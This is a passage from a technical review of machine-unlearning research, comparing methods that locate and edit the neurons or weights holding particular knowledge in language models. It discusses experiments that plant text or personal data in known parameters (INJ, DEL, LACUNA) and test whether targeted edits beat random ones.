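The improvement on Winogrande didn't carry over to another version of the test. The edited model scored only 61.0% in a standard evaluation toolkit, which may present the questions differently. The model had probably learned the format or particular content of its training examples.

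Training on one narrow task also does little to protect other abilities, which may help explain the fall in general utility. When Chen and colleagues combined several tasks into one retain set, general utility rose with each added task. With seven tasks, it matched the level reached with MMLU as the retain set. But adding tasks also created more conflict nodes and weakened forgetting.

### What each group of nodes contributed

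Chen and colleagues tested CLUE with parts removed or changed, using SST-2 as the retain set. The columns show the change from full CLUE in percentage points. Forgetting is the share of WMDP questions the model gets wrong.

| Change to the method | Forgetting | Retain accuracy | General utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the forget-node stage | −4.5 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| Train the whole network in the second stage | −0.5 | −26.4 | −5.3 |
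| Train conflict nodes before forget nodes | −2.4 | −19.2 | −1.9 |
| Use gradient ascent in both stages | −2.1 | −52.9 | −2.6 |

Full CLUE raised the share of wrong answers by 28.8 points, from 44.5% to 73.3%. Training only the shared nodes, without the forget-node stage, raised it by 24.3 points, or 84% as much. A forget-only mask, which leaves the shared nodes unchanged, might therefore have missed most of the forgetting.

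Restricting the second stage to conflict nodes helped, since training the whole network instead produced almost the same forgetting but much lower retain accuracy. But freezing any half of the network might also limit the damage, so this result doesn't establish that the solver had found the right nodes. A comparison with the same number of randomly chosen nodes would test whether the solver's choice mattered.

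Chen and colleagues also repeated the search after unlearning. With Bool as the retain set, conflict nodes fell from 44% to 16% and forget nodes rose from 4% to 19%. They conclude that CLUE had separated the two circuits. But the edited model refuses the forget-set questions, so the new forget circuit may show how it produces refusals rather than where any remaining knowledge is.

### How many neurons are shared?

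Published counts vary widely. In *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) took the output vectors of a model's last four layers and selected the 5% of components that varied most across examples from the forget set, then did the same for the retain set. Their score uses activations, not effects on the output. The table compares the overlap between the two selections with the counts from SIMU and CLUE.

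| Method | Unit | Units selected for the forget set | Share of those that also matter for the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMU, OLMo-1B on LUME | component of a feed-forward layer's output | 60–70% | 77–91%, depending on how one reads the figure |
| CLUE, Zephyr-7B on WMDP Cyber | circuit node | 48% | 67–92% |
| Causal Routing, four models on TOFU | component of a layer's output | 5% in each of four layers | 27–59% |

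Overlap is evidence of entanglement only to the extent that it exceeds chance, so the highest percentages are not necessarily the strongest evidence. Two random selections of 60% of the neurons would share about 60% of their members, so SIMU's overlap is only moderately above chance. The Causal Routing experiment selects 5%, and its overlap is 5 to 12 times what chance would produce. The same comparison can't be made for CLUE because the paper doesn't give the size of the retain circuit. Overlap also depends on the unit being counted, because a whole feed-forward layer is far more likely to serve two purposes than one of its hidden units. None of these counts can establish whether the labels are right, which requires a model whose storage sites are known in advance.

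Prenkaj and colleagues conclude that most of the components they selected are specific to the forget set. This holds for three of their models, where the overlap was 27% (Llama), 38% (DeepSeek) and 46% (Phi), but not for Qwen, where it was 59%. A component that just misses the top 5% on the retain set may still matter for that set.

Their method adds a small network that reads the text at each position and multiplies each selected component by a number between 0 and 1, rather than giving each neuron a permanent label. After training, these numbers averaged 0.01 to 0.06 on the forget set and 0.79 to 0.85 on the retain set, so the same component could be almost off for one text and mostly on for another. As with Neuron Adjust, anyone who has the model can switch the edit off.

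With this kind of edit, more sharing did not make forgetting harder. On the smallest TOFU forget set, Qwen had the largest overlap and forgot the most. Its forgetting score rose from 0.04 to 0.98, and its utility rose from 0.48 to 0.50. Llama had the smallest overlap but reached a forgetting score of only 0.67. Selecting fewer components did not protect utility either. When Prenkaj and colleagues selected the top 1% in Phi instead of the top 5%, its utility fell from 0.38 to 0.08. They found that the added network suppressed the selected components more strongly when there were fewer of them.

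## Tests with knowledge planted in known neurons

To check whether a localisation method has chosen the right neurons, a researcher needs to know which neurons those are, and in an ordinary language model nobody does. Boglioni and colleagues object that scoring a method against the neurons selected by an established attribution method is circular, because a high score only shows that the two methods agree, and they may agree because they share the same error. In the worked example, all three formulas put the format neuron E in their top two, so scoring one against another would have counted that error as correct.

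Measuring how much a method's selections for different facts overlap doesn't show whether it found the right neurons either. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) selected about four neurons per fact, once by gradient attribution and once by the size of the activation. Two unrelated facts shared 1.92 neurons on average under the activation ranking, but only 0.09 under gradient attribution. Two facts of the same kind shared 2.85 and 1.23, respectively. Ranking by activation therefore seems to select neurons that respond to many prompts. But low overlap isn't enough to validate gradient attribution, since four neurons picked at random for each fact would overlap even less.

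A successful edit doesn't by itself show that a concept is stored at the edited place, because edits at unrelated places may work equally well. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) tested edits meant to control a model's truthfulness. It sampled 24 attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) at random and searched for the best edit to each one alone. For five of them, that single edit worked as well as editing 16 heads together. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts in the model GPT-J and similarly found that knowing how strongly a tracing method tied a fact to a layer explained only 0.1% more of the variation in editing success than knowing the layer alone.

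Researchers can avoid the circle by deciding where a model will store a text before the model sees it.

### Planting a sentence and searching for it

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, planted 156 sentences in known neurons. The sentences define things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and were new to the models, whose training text was older. In this test, called INJ (for "injection"), a neuron is a hidden unit of a feed-forward layer.

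For each sentence, Chang and colleagues took a fresh copy of the model and picked 1% or 0.1% of its value vectors at random, across all layers. They trained only those vectors until the loss on the sentence fell below 0.05, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 95% for each correct token. A localisation method then selected a fixed percentage of the neurons in every layer. Its score was

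recall = (planted neurons it selected) / (all planted neurons).

They compared five methods:

- Activations multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its value vector and averages the result over the tokens.
- Integrated gradients is the type of gradient attribution that DEPN uses.
- Zero-Out silences one neuron at a time and measures how much worse the model recites the text.
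- Slimming and Hard Concrete, both adapted from research on pruning, learn a mask over all the neurons at once and look for a small set that still lets the model recite the text.

All five methods did much better than random selection. Hard Concrete had the highest recall, slightly ahead of Slimming. Zero-Out and integrated gradients came next, with about the same recall, and Activations came last. In three of the four models, Hard Concrete found more than 80% of the neurons that held the sentence when those made up 0.1% of all neurons and it selected 0.5%. Random selection would find 0.5% of them.

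A method with high recall can still select mostly wrong neurons. GPT2-XL has 307,200 hidden units, so planting a sentence in 0.1% of them uses about 307. A method that selects 0.5% chooses 1,536. With a recall of 80%, about 246 of those are correct and 1,290 are not, so editing the whole selection would change about five neurons that don't hold the sentence for every one that does.

It is also uncertain exactly which neurons store the memory, because some of the trained neurons may not contribute to it, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a neuron whose activation stays near zero throughout the sentence can store almost none of it. When the sentence is planted in fewer neurons, the model is more likely to need all of them. All the methods had higher recall when 0.1% of neurons were trained than when 1% were, although the task was ten times harder for random selection.

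The design of the test also puts activations at a disadvantage, because training changed the value vectors but left the keys frozen. If a neuron has an activation of 0.5 and planting lengthens its value vector from 1 to 1.4, its score rises from 0.5 to 0.7, but its activation stays at 0.5 unless edits in earlier layers change the input. Those edits would affect the activations of planted and unplanted neurons alike. The Activations score therefore probably succeeded because it includes the length of the value vectors.

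An activation gap doesn't depend on that length, so it should do little better than chance in this test. That result would be weak evidence about its performance on ordinary models, because ordinary training also changes the keys.

### Removing text that the model memorised by itself

The companion test, DEL (for "deletion"), uses text that models memorised during their original training, such as mailing addresses, web addresses, Bible verses and lines of Shakespeare. Nobody knows where a model stores these, so Chang and colleagues silenced the neurons that a method selected for one passage and measured how much the model forgot of that passage and of the other memorised passages. The table shows how many percentage points the share of correctly predicted tokens fell when they silenced 0.5% of the neurons. They did not report Zero-Out for the larger model.

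| Method | GPT2-XL, target | GPT2-XL, other passages | Pythia-6.9B, target | Pythia-6.9B, other passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 | 4.8 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 | 6.4 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Zero-Out | 46.1 | 4.8 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 | 3.4 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activations | 29.5 | 4.7 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Activations again came last among the five methods, and its edits were also the least specific. In GPT2-XL, accuracy fell about 6 times as much on the target passage as on other passages under Activations, and about 12 times as much under integrated gradients. In Pythia-6.9B, the ratios were about 3 and 7. However, the methods that most reduced accuracy on the target were not the most specific. When Chang and colleagues raised the share of neurons silenced by Hard Concrete in Pythia-6.9B from 0.1% to 0.5%, the loss on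 the target doubled, from 29.2 to 57.7 points, while the loss on other passages almost quadrupled, from 3.8 to 14.7.

Zero-Out measures the effect of silencing one neuron, which is close to what DEL measures, yet it didn't perform best. Chang and colleagues infer that the effects of silencing single neurons don't reliably predict the effect of silencing many together. They suggest that Slimming and Hard Concrete do better because these methods evaluate many neurons at once.

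The memories also extended over many layers. In GPT2-XL, silencing about 300 neurons spread evenly over 47 layers erased the target much more effectively than silencing the same number in any single layer, except layer 1. Silencing neurons in layer 1 also badly damaged the other passages, probably because the lowest layers do basic processing used for all text.

Much of the damage from Hard Concrete's edits fell on related text. Silencing the neurons selected for one mailing address also made the model forget other addresses, and silencing those for a poem could affect its recall of Shakespeare or the Bible. Chang and colleagues found web pages that collect famous quotations from several of these sources, so the model may have learned the quotations together. They leave open whether the methods are too crude to separate the passages or the model uses shared neurons for them, in which case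 no method could separate them perfectly. INJ can't show which explanation is right because each copy of the model has only one planted sentence.

INJ and DEL ranked the methods in nearly the same order, which supports the ranking, but the ranking may not hold for other tasks. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) used tasks for which earlier researchers had listed the neurons in layer 18 that help compute the answer. Several methods that learn a mask found these neurons no more often than random selection would. The paper's own method matched or beat integrated gradients under one setting of its optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the mask during training) but did no better than chance under another. However, the list of neurons came from analysing a trained model, so the circularity problem affects this test in a way that it doesn't affect INJ.

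### Selected neurons against random neurons

Chang and colleagues tested how well methods find neurons, but not whether finding them improves unlearning. Lee and colleagues tested this on the TOFU benchmark. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B on all the fictitious authors, then tried to make the models forget 10% of the data. Each localisation method scored the value vectors, one for each hidden unit, and NPO could change only the top-scoring 10%. For comparison, they also ran NPO on a random 10% of the vectors.

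Methods are hard to compare at a single stopping point because one may have forgotten more while another has retained more. Lee and colleagues therefore compared them along the whole trade-off between forgetting and retention, using extraction strength, the fraction of an answer that the model can complete exactly given its beginning. If the model needs the first 3 tokens of a 10-token answer, the extraction strength is about 0.7. They measured forgetting as 1 minus the average extraction strength on the forget set, and retention as the average on the retain set.

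After unlearning, they mixed the weights of the original model θₒ and the unlearned model θ:

mixed weights = (1 − α) × θₒ + α × θ.

Raising α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 gives 21 models, from no unlearning to full unlearning. The score is the area under the curve of retention against forgetting. If a model starts with both datasets fully memorised, a method that erases both at the same rate scores 0.5, and one that erases only the forget set scores 1.

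They also reported TOFU's forget quality once the model had lost 5% of its utility. Forget quality is the p-value from TOFU's comparison with a retain-only model. It is given here as a logarithm, so values closer to zero are better. MemFlex and WAGLE in the table are gradient-based localisation methods.

| Vectors changed | Llama, area | Llama, forget quality | OLMo, area | OLMo, forget quality |
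|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random selection was best in every column, but how far Activations fell behind depended on the measure. On Llama, its area was only 0.007 below that of random selection, and the standard deviation across three random selections was 0.005. On OLMo, the gap was 0.040 and the standard deviation was only 0.001. Forget quality showed the opposite pattern, with a clear deficit on Llama and a small one on OLMo. The evidence that Activations did worse than random selection is therefore mixed, but there is no sign that it did better.

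None of these runs came close to matching the retrained model. Before unlearning, forget quality was −20.37 on Llama and −21.10 on OLMo, and the best result in the table is −14.13. Forget quality is the logarithm of a p-value, so a p-value of 0.05 would be about −1.3 in base 10 or −3.0 with the natural logarithm.

Lee and colleagues used the Activations score from the INJ test, which measures responses to the forget set without subtracting responses to the retain set, so this experiment did not test an activation gap. A shared neuron like B would rank highly. The learning rates they chose fit this explanation. They set the rate for each selection so that the model forgot almost everything, and the vectors chosen by Activations needed only a sixth of the rate for random vectors. The score seems to have found vectors that strongly influence the output, but they probably influenced the retained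 answers too.

MemFlex and WAGLE do compare the two datasets, but they did no better. MemFlex selects vectors with a large gradient on the forget set if the retain gradient points in a different direction, though the directions need to differ by only about 18 degrees. WAGLE multiplies each weight by its forget gradient and subtracts a penalty where the forget and retain gradients point the same way. These results make it less likely that subtracting retain activations would have fixed the activation score, but they don't rule it out.

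Lee and colleagues had adapted both methods to score whole value vectors, so they also ran WAGLE on individual weights, as its designers intended. The area was 0.532, against 0.536 for random weights, but this test selected 80% of the weights, which hardly counts as localisation. They also tried WAGLE with 5% of the vectors, and with RMU instead of NPO. In both cases its area was 0.005 higher than that of random selection, but its forget quality was worse.

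### Unlearning in the right place and in the wrong place

The localisation methods may have failed because they chose the wrong vectors, or because choosing the right ones doesn't help. To separate these possibilities, Lee and colleagues planted the forget set in vectors they had chosen themselves:

1. They fine-tuned the model on the retain set, with every weight free to change. This produced a reference model that had never seen the forgotten authors.
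2. They picked 10% of the value vectors at random and trained only these on the forget set.
3. They then made the model unlearn the forget set in two separate runs. The oracle run could change only the planted vectors. The random run could change only an equally large selection of other vectors.

The oracle has an advantage over the random run because it can recover the reference model exactly by reversing the changes from step 2. The random run can't do this because the planted vectors are frozen.

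Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with five random selections and four unlearning objectives. Besides NPO and RMU, they used WGA, a form of gradient ascent that gives more weight to tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and DPO, which trains the model to answer "I don't know" instead of giving the original answer. The table shows the average area under the trade-off curve.

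| Objective | Llama, random | Llama, oracle | p-value | OLMo, random | OLMo, oracle | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.61 | 0.609 | 0.605 | 0.64 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.71 | 0.638 | 0.639 | 0.52 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.66 | 0.561 | 0.568 | 0.36 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.37 | 0.437 | 0.439 | 0.62 |

The oracle had the larger area in four of the eight comparisons and the better forget quality in five. All sixteen p-values were above 0.3. On LUME's fake personal details, the area was 0.482 for the oracle and 0.473 for the random run (p = 0.44).

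High p-values don't prove that the two runs are equally good. The areas typically varied by 0.01 to 0.03 between selections, so a real advantage of 0.01 could have gone unnoticed. An advantage of 0.040, the margin by which random selection beat Activations on OLMo, would probably have been visible. The choice of objective mattered much more than the choice of vectors. On Llama, NPO's area was about 0.13 larger than DPO's, whereas the largest difference between oracle and random in the table is 0.007.

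Lee and colleagues conclude that effective unlearning doesn't depend on one fixed set of parameters, and their results support this for output behaviour. But the random run left every planted vector unchanged, so it must have compensated for the stored change elsewhere rather than removing it from the weights. The scores also can't show whether the oracle run reversed the planted changes or compensated for them within the same vectors.

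### Matching the layer outputs

All four objectives influence the weights only indirectly, through the model's predictions or its internal activations. Lee and colleagues suspected that the oracle might do better with more direct guidance, so they trained Llama to minimize the L2 (straight-line) distance between each feed-forward layer's output and the same layer's output in the reference model.

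Changing random vectors still reproduced the reference outputs about as well as changing the planted ones, and the trade-off curves for forgetting and retention were similar. The comparison used three random selections and one planted selection, on Llama only.

This is possible because a feed-forward layer adds up the contributions of many neurons. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 1 on a question about a forgotten author, and planting added a vector p to the first neuron's value vector. The layer's output then contains an extra p. Subtracting p from the second neuron's value vector cancels it and restores the output from before planting.

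The cancellation works only if the two activations stay in proportion. If a reworded question gives activations of 1 and 0.5, the output contains p − 0.5p, so half of the planted signal returns. If a retained question activates only the second neuron, the edit adds an unwanted −p. Reversing the change in the first neuron would avoid both errors. With thousands of neurons to adjust, training can find combinations that cancel the signal on many inputs, which may be why the random runs did so well.

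Such an edit may leave the model vulnerable to relearning. Lee and colleagues did not test for this, but in Boglioni and colleagues' LACUNA experiments, less personal data resurfaced after unlearning with an oracle method than with other methods.

### Where knowledge is stored and where to edit it

Accurately locating a fact in a model may not show where best to edit it. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) planted synthetic facts through known sets of parameters and then tried to locate them. Their storage score ranked a true location above a false one 98.1% of the time, but the place where a fact was stored was the better place to edit for only 17 of 36 targets. Editing through a LoRA adapter gave the better result for 35 of the 36.

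The figure of 17 out of 36 is close to chance, which can be explained if editing one of the two places nearly always worked better. The place where a fact was stored would then match the better place to edit only when the fact happened to be planted there. The result shows that finding where a fact is stored doesn't guarantee a good choice of where to edit. It is weaker evidence that where a fact is stored makes no difference, because the adapter's general advantage could hide a smaller benefit from editing in the right place.

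The best neurons to edit also depended on the unlearning objective. On a variant of TOFU, Qian and colleagues selected the same number of neurons for NPO and for SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO that doesn't need a frozen copy of the original model. Only about a quarter of the neurons selected for one objective were also selected for the other, even though both started from the same model and so had the knowledge stored in the same place.

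They propose ranking neurons by what the planned update would do. For each neuron, they estimate how much the first training step would help forgetting, subtract the damage it would do to the retained data or other protected behaviour, and divide the result by the step's effect on neutral text. Like an activation gap, this score compares the forget set with the retain set, but it uses the effects of an edit instead of responses to text. Combined with a step that can replace some of the neurons during training, it beat ten other ways of selecting neurons in 19 of 20 comparisons, although several margins were close to zero.

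### Planted text and ordinary memories

Planting keeps new knowledge more separate than ordinary training does. Lee and colleagues first trained the model on the retain set, then froze everything except a tenth of the value vectors and trained those on the forget set. On Llama, the second stage used a learning rate 20 times that of the first. They chose 10% because the model then learned the forget set about as well as when all its weights could change. They acknowledge that their findings may not apply to models trained in the usual way.

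*Memorization Sinks* (2025) suggests that the difference matters. It found that memorised passages resembling normal writing were significantly harder to remove after training than highly unusual "canary" sequences. It also shows, in a simplified mathematical setting, that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, favours solutions in which memorisation and general ability share mechanisms. Freezing most of the network limits this sharing.

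The recall figures from INJ are probably higher than they would be for ordinary memories, which may have no clear boundary to find. This objection is weaker against Lee and colleagues' oracle result, because a clean separation should have helped the oracle, yet it produced no measurable gain in the model's outputs.

Both studies also searched only feed-forward layers. The planted text could only be there, but ordinary memorisation also involves attention layers, which connect the start of a memorised passage to its continuation. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) concentrates on attention for this reason. A search limited to feed-forward neurons can score well on planted sentences and still miss part of what a model uses to recite text it memorised in ordinary training.

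## Tests with personal data planted in known weights

Lee and colleagues planted knowledge in whole value vectors and measured how unlearning changed the model's outputs. Boglioni and colleagues built LACUNA to test whether unlearning methods change the weights that hold the data. They planted personal details in individual weights, in both attention and feed-forward layers, and also checked whether the details came back after a little more training.

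### Six groups of people, six sets of weights

The people are fictional and come from PANORAMA, a synthetic corpus that presents each person's details as they might appear online, in encyclopaedia-style articles, forum posts and marketplace listings. Boglioni and colleagues split 1,200 of these profiles into six groups. For each group they randomly selected 5% of the eligible weights, with no weight assigned to more than one group. All weights were eligible except those in the input embeddings (the vectors that represent incoming tokens), the normalisation layers and the last two transformer layers.

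They then continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text, 1.4 billion tokens about the profiles, and 2 billion tokens of questions and answers about them. Examples about people in the first group could change only the weights assigned to that group, while ordinary text could change all the weights. Unlike Chang and colleagues' models, which were trained on the planted sentence alone, these models kept learning general language while they memorised the profiles. Their scores on four general benchmarks stayed close to those of the original models.

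The groups needed a fairly large share of the weights. With 1% or 2% per group, neither model memorised enough to be useful. Both did with 5%, but still memorised fewer profiles than models that could change every weight.

The tests cover email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers. For each type, Boglioni and colleagues chose 200 people whose detail the model had memorised, 100 from three groups to forget and 100 from three groups to keep. The forget mask, which combines the weights of the three forget groups, covers 15% of the eligible weights.

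The forget and retain sets always contain different kinds of detail, such as licence numbers to forget and email addresses to keep, because some methods did badly when both sets had the same kind. This makes the test easier to pass, since a method that damages the model's ability to give anyone's licence number would still look selective. An edit to the format neuron E would look selective in the same way if the retain set contained no contact records.

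### Measuring where an edit lands

To measure localisation precision, Boglioni and colleagues give every weight a change score and compute the ROC AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen weight in the forget mask has a higher change score than a randomly chosen weight outside it, with ties counting as half. Suppose two weights in the mask have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three outside it have scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The weight in the mask has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A method that changes weights without regard to the mask gets 0.5.

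The simplest change score is the size of the change. Others measure how far unlearning reversed the change made by planting, or compare the edit with the same method's edit to a model without data planted in those weights. Each method's result is the highest AUC among its scores, which favors the method.

However, the forget mask is much broader than the forget set. The three forget groups contain about 600 people, and the planted questions cover up to 27 attributes of each, but a method has to remove only one attribute of 100 people. If an edit changes a share c of the weights in the mask and nothing else, the unchanged weights in the mask tie with all the weights outside it, and ranking weights by size of change gives an AUC of 0.5 + c/2. A perfect edit that needed to change only a tenth of the mask would therefore score 0.55.

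The oracle in this test is gradient difference with changes allowed only inside the forget mask. On the 1B model's email addresses it scored 0.915, which by the same formula would mean it changed about 83% of the planted weights. The score confirms that the edit stayed inside the mask and reached most of it, but not that the oracle found the email addresses among everything else planted there.

### Forgetting without precision

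Boglioni and colleagues compared the oracle with three existing methods. SimNPO can change weights anywhere in the network. AlphaEdit rewrites the output matrices of a few feed-forward layers, using only directions that should leave other knowledge unaffected. In this comparison, MemFlex selects whole modules and trains only those, whereas Lee and colleagues applied it to single value vectors. The table gives the results for email addresses. "Tokens correct" is the share of an answer's tokens that the model still predicts correctly, and the MMLU column gives the change in percentage points.

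| Model and method | Forget set, tokens correct | Retain set, tokens correct | MMLU | Precision (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| 1B, MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| 1B, SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| 1B, oracle | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 | 0.915 |
| 7B, AlphaEdit | 37.1% | 69.2% | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| 7B, MemFlex | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
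| 7B, SimNPO | 9.8% | 100% | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| 7B, oracle | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 | 0.911 |

SimNPO was nearly as effective as the oracle at making the 1B model forget. The model still predicted more tokens correctly after SimNPO than after the oracle, but the probability of the correct address fell to 0.9%, compared with 0.0% for the oracle. For phone numbers, SimNPO left fewer tokens correct than the oracle (1.7% compared with 6.3%). Its precision never exceeded 0.516 for any kind of detail on either model, so a model can stop giving the planted answers even when the edit hardly distinguishes planted weights from others.

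Even SimNPO's small margin over chance may have little to do with the forget set. When Boglioni and colleagues also counted the retain groups' weights as planted, its AUC for email addresses on the 1B model rose from 0.515 to 0.519. If SimNPO treated the forget and retain groups' weights alike, an AUC of 0.519 on the combined mask would imply about 0.516 on the forget mask alone, close to the actual 0.515. The same calculation comes within about 0.002 of the actual score for every other kind of detail on both models. Random edits could produce this pattern in one of the change scores. That score measures the fraction of the change from planting that unlearning reversed, which tends to be higher for weights that moved further during planting.

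SimNPO lowered the 1B model's MMLU score only slightly, but it lowered the 7B model's score by 25 to 31 points, depending on which of the four kinds of personal detail it unlearned. The oracle never lowered the score by more than 1.5 points. On ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, SimNPO lowered the 1B model's score by 18 points when it unlearned email addresses and by 36 when it unlearned phone numbers. The changes on ARC-Easy are all multiples of two points, which suggests a sample of only 50 questions, but a fall of 36 points is too large to dismiss.

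AlphaEdit damaged the details it should have kept about as much as those it should have removed. Boglioni and colleagues attribute this to the shared question-and-answer format, which makes the activations for the two sets overlap. The activations overlap even though the two sets were planted in completely separate weights.

MemFlex did more damage than the table shows. After unlearning email addresses with MemFlex, the 7B model still ranked every correct token of the retained answers first, but its average probability for those answers had fallen to 0.0%, compared with 99.9% after the oracle's edit. A test that checks only the top-ranked token would count this as perfect retention.

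### Which details came back

After unlearning, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned each model on details it had memorised about other people, who were in neither set. They then counted how many of the 100 forgotten people's details the model revealed at least once in 200 prompting attempts. The fine-tuning trained adapters in only the last two layers, using the same procedure that had taught the models to answer questions. Those layers held no planted personal data, and the fine-tuning data did not include the forgotten details, so anything that reappeared must have survived in the rest of the network.

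Many email addresses came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and fewest after the oracle. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precision is linked to real erasure. But for phone numbers and licence numbers, SimNPO and the oracle were equally robust, although their precision differed as much as it did for email addresses. MemFlex, with a precision of 0.500, also leaked no phone numbers on the 7B model.

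A method's precision is a poor predictor of how well it resists relearning. SimNPO's AUC is about 0.015 above AlphaEdit's and 0.4 below the oracle's, yet its resistance to relearning is much closer to the oracle's. Some details may be harder to remove than others, since SimNPO and the oracle leaked the licence numbers of exactly the same people. The relearning attack is also mild, and the 7B model leaked less under it than the 1B model did, so a stronger attack might produce different gaps between the methods.

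### Why the oracle gained more than in the earlier experiment

Lee and colleagues found no measurable benefit from unlearning in the right place, while LACUNA's oracle did better than its rivals. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Lee and colleagues looked only at outputs. LACUNA's results for SimNPO agree with theirs, since SimNPO achieved strong forgetting with almost no precision. LACUNA also tested whether knowledge returns, which Lee and colleagues did not.

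Lee and colleagues compared their oracle with a random selection of the same size under the same objective, but LACUNA has no such control. Its oracle freezes everything outside the forget mask, so it differs from SimNPO in where it may edit and how many weights it may change, and it also uses a different objective. Any of these differences could account for its advantage. Given the earlier result, location is unlikely to explain the oracle's better score on MMLU. Freezing most of the network or using a gentler objective could have protected general ability just as well even if the oracle had edited the wrong weights.

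Location is a more plausible explanation for the difference in relearning, because an edit outside the mask leaves the planted weights unchanged. To test this, researchers could run gradient difference inside the forget mask and, separately, inside a random mask of the same size, bring both models to the same level of forgetting, and then try to recover the data. Location would explain the difference if the model edited inside the random mask leaked more. If both models leaked equally, LACUNA's oracle would be robust for some other reason.

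### Whole neurons in a test of single weights

LACUNA did not include any method that uses activation gaps, and its design would give such a method almost no chance of a good score. Take a neuron with 4,096 eligible weights. Each weight has a 15% chance of belonging to the forget mask, so the neuron will contain about 614 planted weights. The standard deviation of the planted share is

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 4,096) ≈ 0.0056,

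or about 0.6 percentage points. Roughly 95% of such neurons have a planted share between 13.9% and 16.1%. There are no "private" neurons to find.

Even when given the mask, a method that edits whole neurons can reach an expected AUC of only about 0.512, slightly less than SimNPO achieved without looking for neurons. This calculation assumes that the method ranks neurons by their planted share and changes all the weights in a neuron by the same amount, with larger changes in higher-ranked neurons. For neurons with more weights, the planted shares are closer together and the best expected AUC is even lower.

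The same problem affects the methods that Boglioni and colleagues did test. MemFlex chooses whole modules, and every module has close to 15% of its weights in the mask, so even an ideal choice of modules would not raise its precision. AlphaEdit edits one matrix in each of five layers, and Boglioni and colleagues took the choice of layers from earlier work instead of running the search on their own models. Both methods' precision was no better when measured only within the parts of the network they edited. That result is evidence against the edits themselves, but LACUNA can't show whether the methods chose the right modules or layers.

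LACUNA makes every neuron a shared neuron, in the sense used for the five-neuron example. The neuron above has about 614 forget weights, about as many retain weights, and almost 2,900 weights that belong to no group. All of these weights have been trained on ordinary text, and deleting the neuron removes them all. A method could still find neurons that respond strongly to the forget set, and silencing them might stop the model from giving the email addresses. But the method's precision would be near 0.5, so a low score would not prove that it had chosen irrelevant neurons.

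The planting experiments of Chang and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues have the opposite bias, because planting data in whole value vectors favours a search for neurons. A version of LACUNA could also plant data in whole neurons. Boglioni and colleagues chose scattered weights because that design requires no assumptions about a model's architecture, but they also tried masks made of complete attention heads and complete feed-forward neurons. In preliminary tests, the models memorised the data about as well with these masks. Masks of whole neurons, with ordinary text in the training mixture and a relearning test at the end, would be a fairer way to test activation gaps.

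### Do models store ordinary knowledge like this?

A random 5% of weights can learn the profiles, but this is weak evidence that unrestricted training would store them there, because other kinds of training also work in random subsets of weights. *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) found that training a small random subset performs about as well as standard methods for fine-tuning few parameters, provided the learning rate is high enough. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that random subsets also suffice for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The chosen weights adapt when training is restricted to them, but unrestricted training could spread the same information differently.

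*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* suggests that directions, which are patterns across a whole weight matrix, are a better unit than single weights or neurons for studying naturally memorised text. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) examined passages that the 7B OLMo-2 model could recite from its training data. They broke each feed-forward weight matrix into directions and ranked these by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move along a direction. Averaged over many texts, general-purpose directions have high curvature, while those used for reciting particular passages have low curvature because the model hardly uses them on most texts.

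In one layer, the half of the directions with the lowest curvature were 23% more active on memorised passages than on other text, while the tenth with the highest curvature were 26% more active on the other text. Removing low-curvature directions suppressed recitation but also harmed arithmetic and the recall of facts. Merullo and colleagues conclude that memorisation is hard to pinpoint and probably highly distributed. A direction usually involves many of a matrix's weights and neurons, so if memories are stored as directions, a mask of single weights or whole neurons describes them badly.

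The best evidence for single neurons comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, who looked for neurons tied to well-known people, places and organisations. They recorded each hidden unit's activation on varied prompts about one name, expressed it as z, the number of standard deviations from its average on general prompts, and ranked the units by

stability = (average z)² / (standard deviation of z).

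This resembles an activation gap with a bonus for consistency. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron for Barack Obama was in an early layer. Multiplying its activation by −3, a stronger intervention than silencing it, cut normalised recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12. Recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The top neuron had a similarly selective effect for 131 of 200 names.

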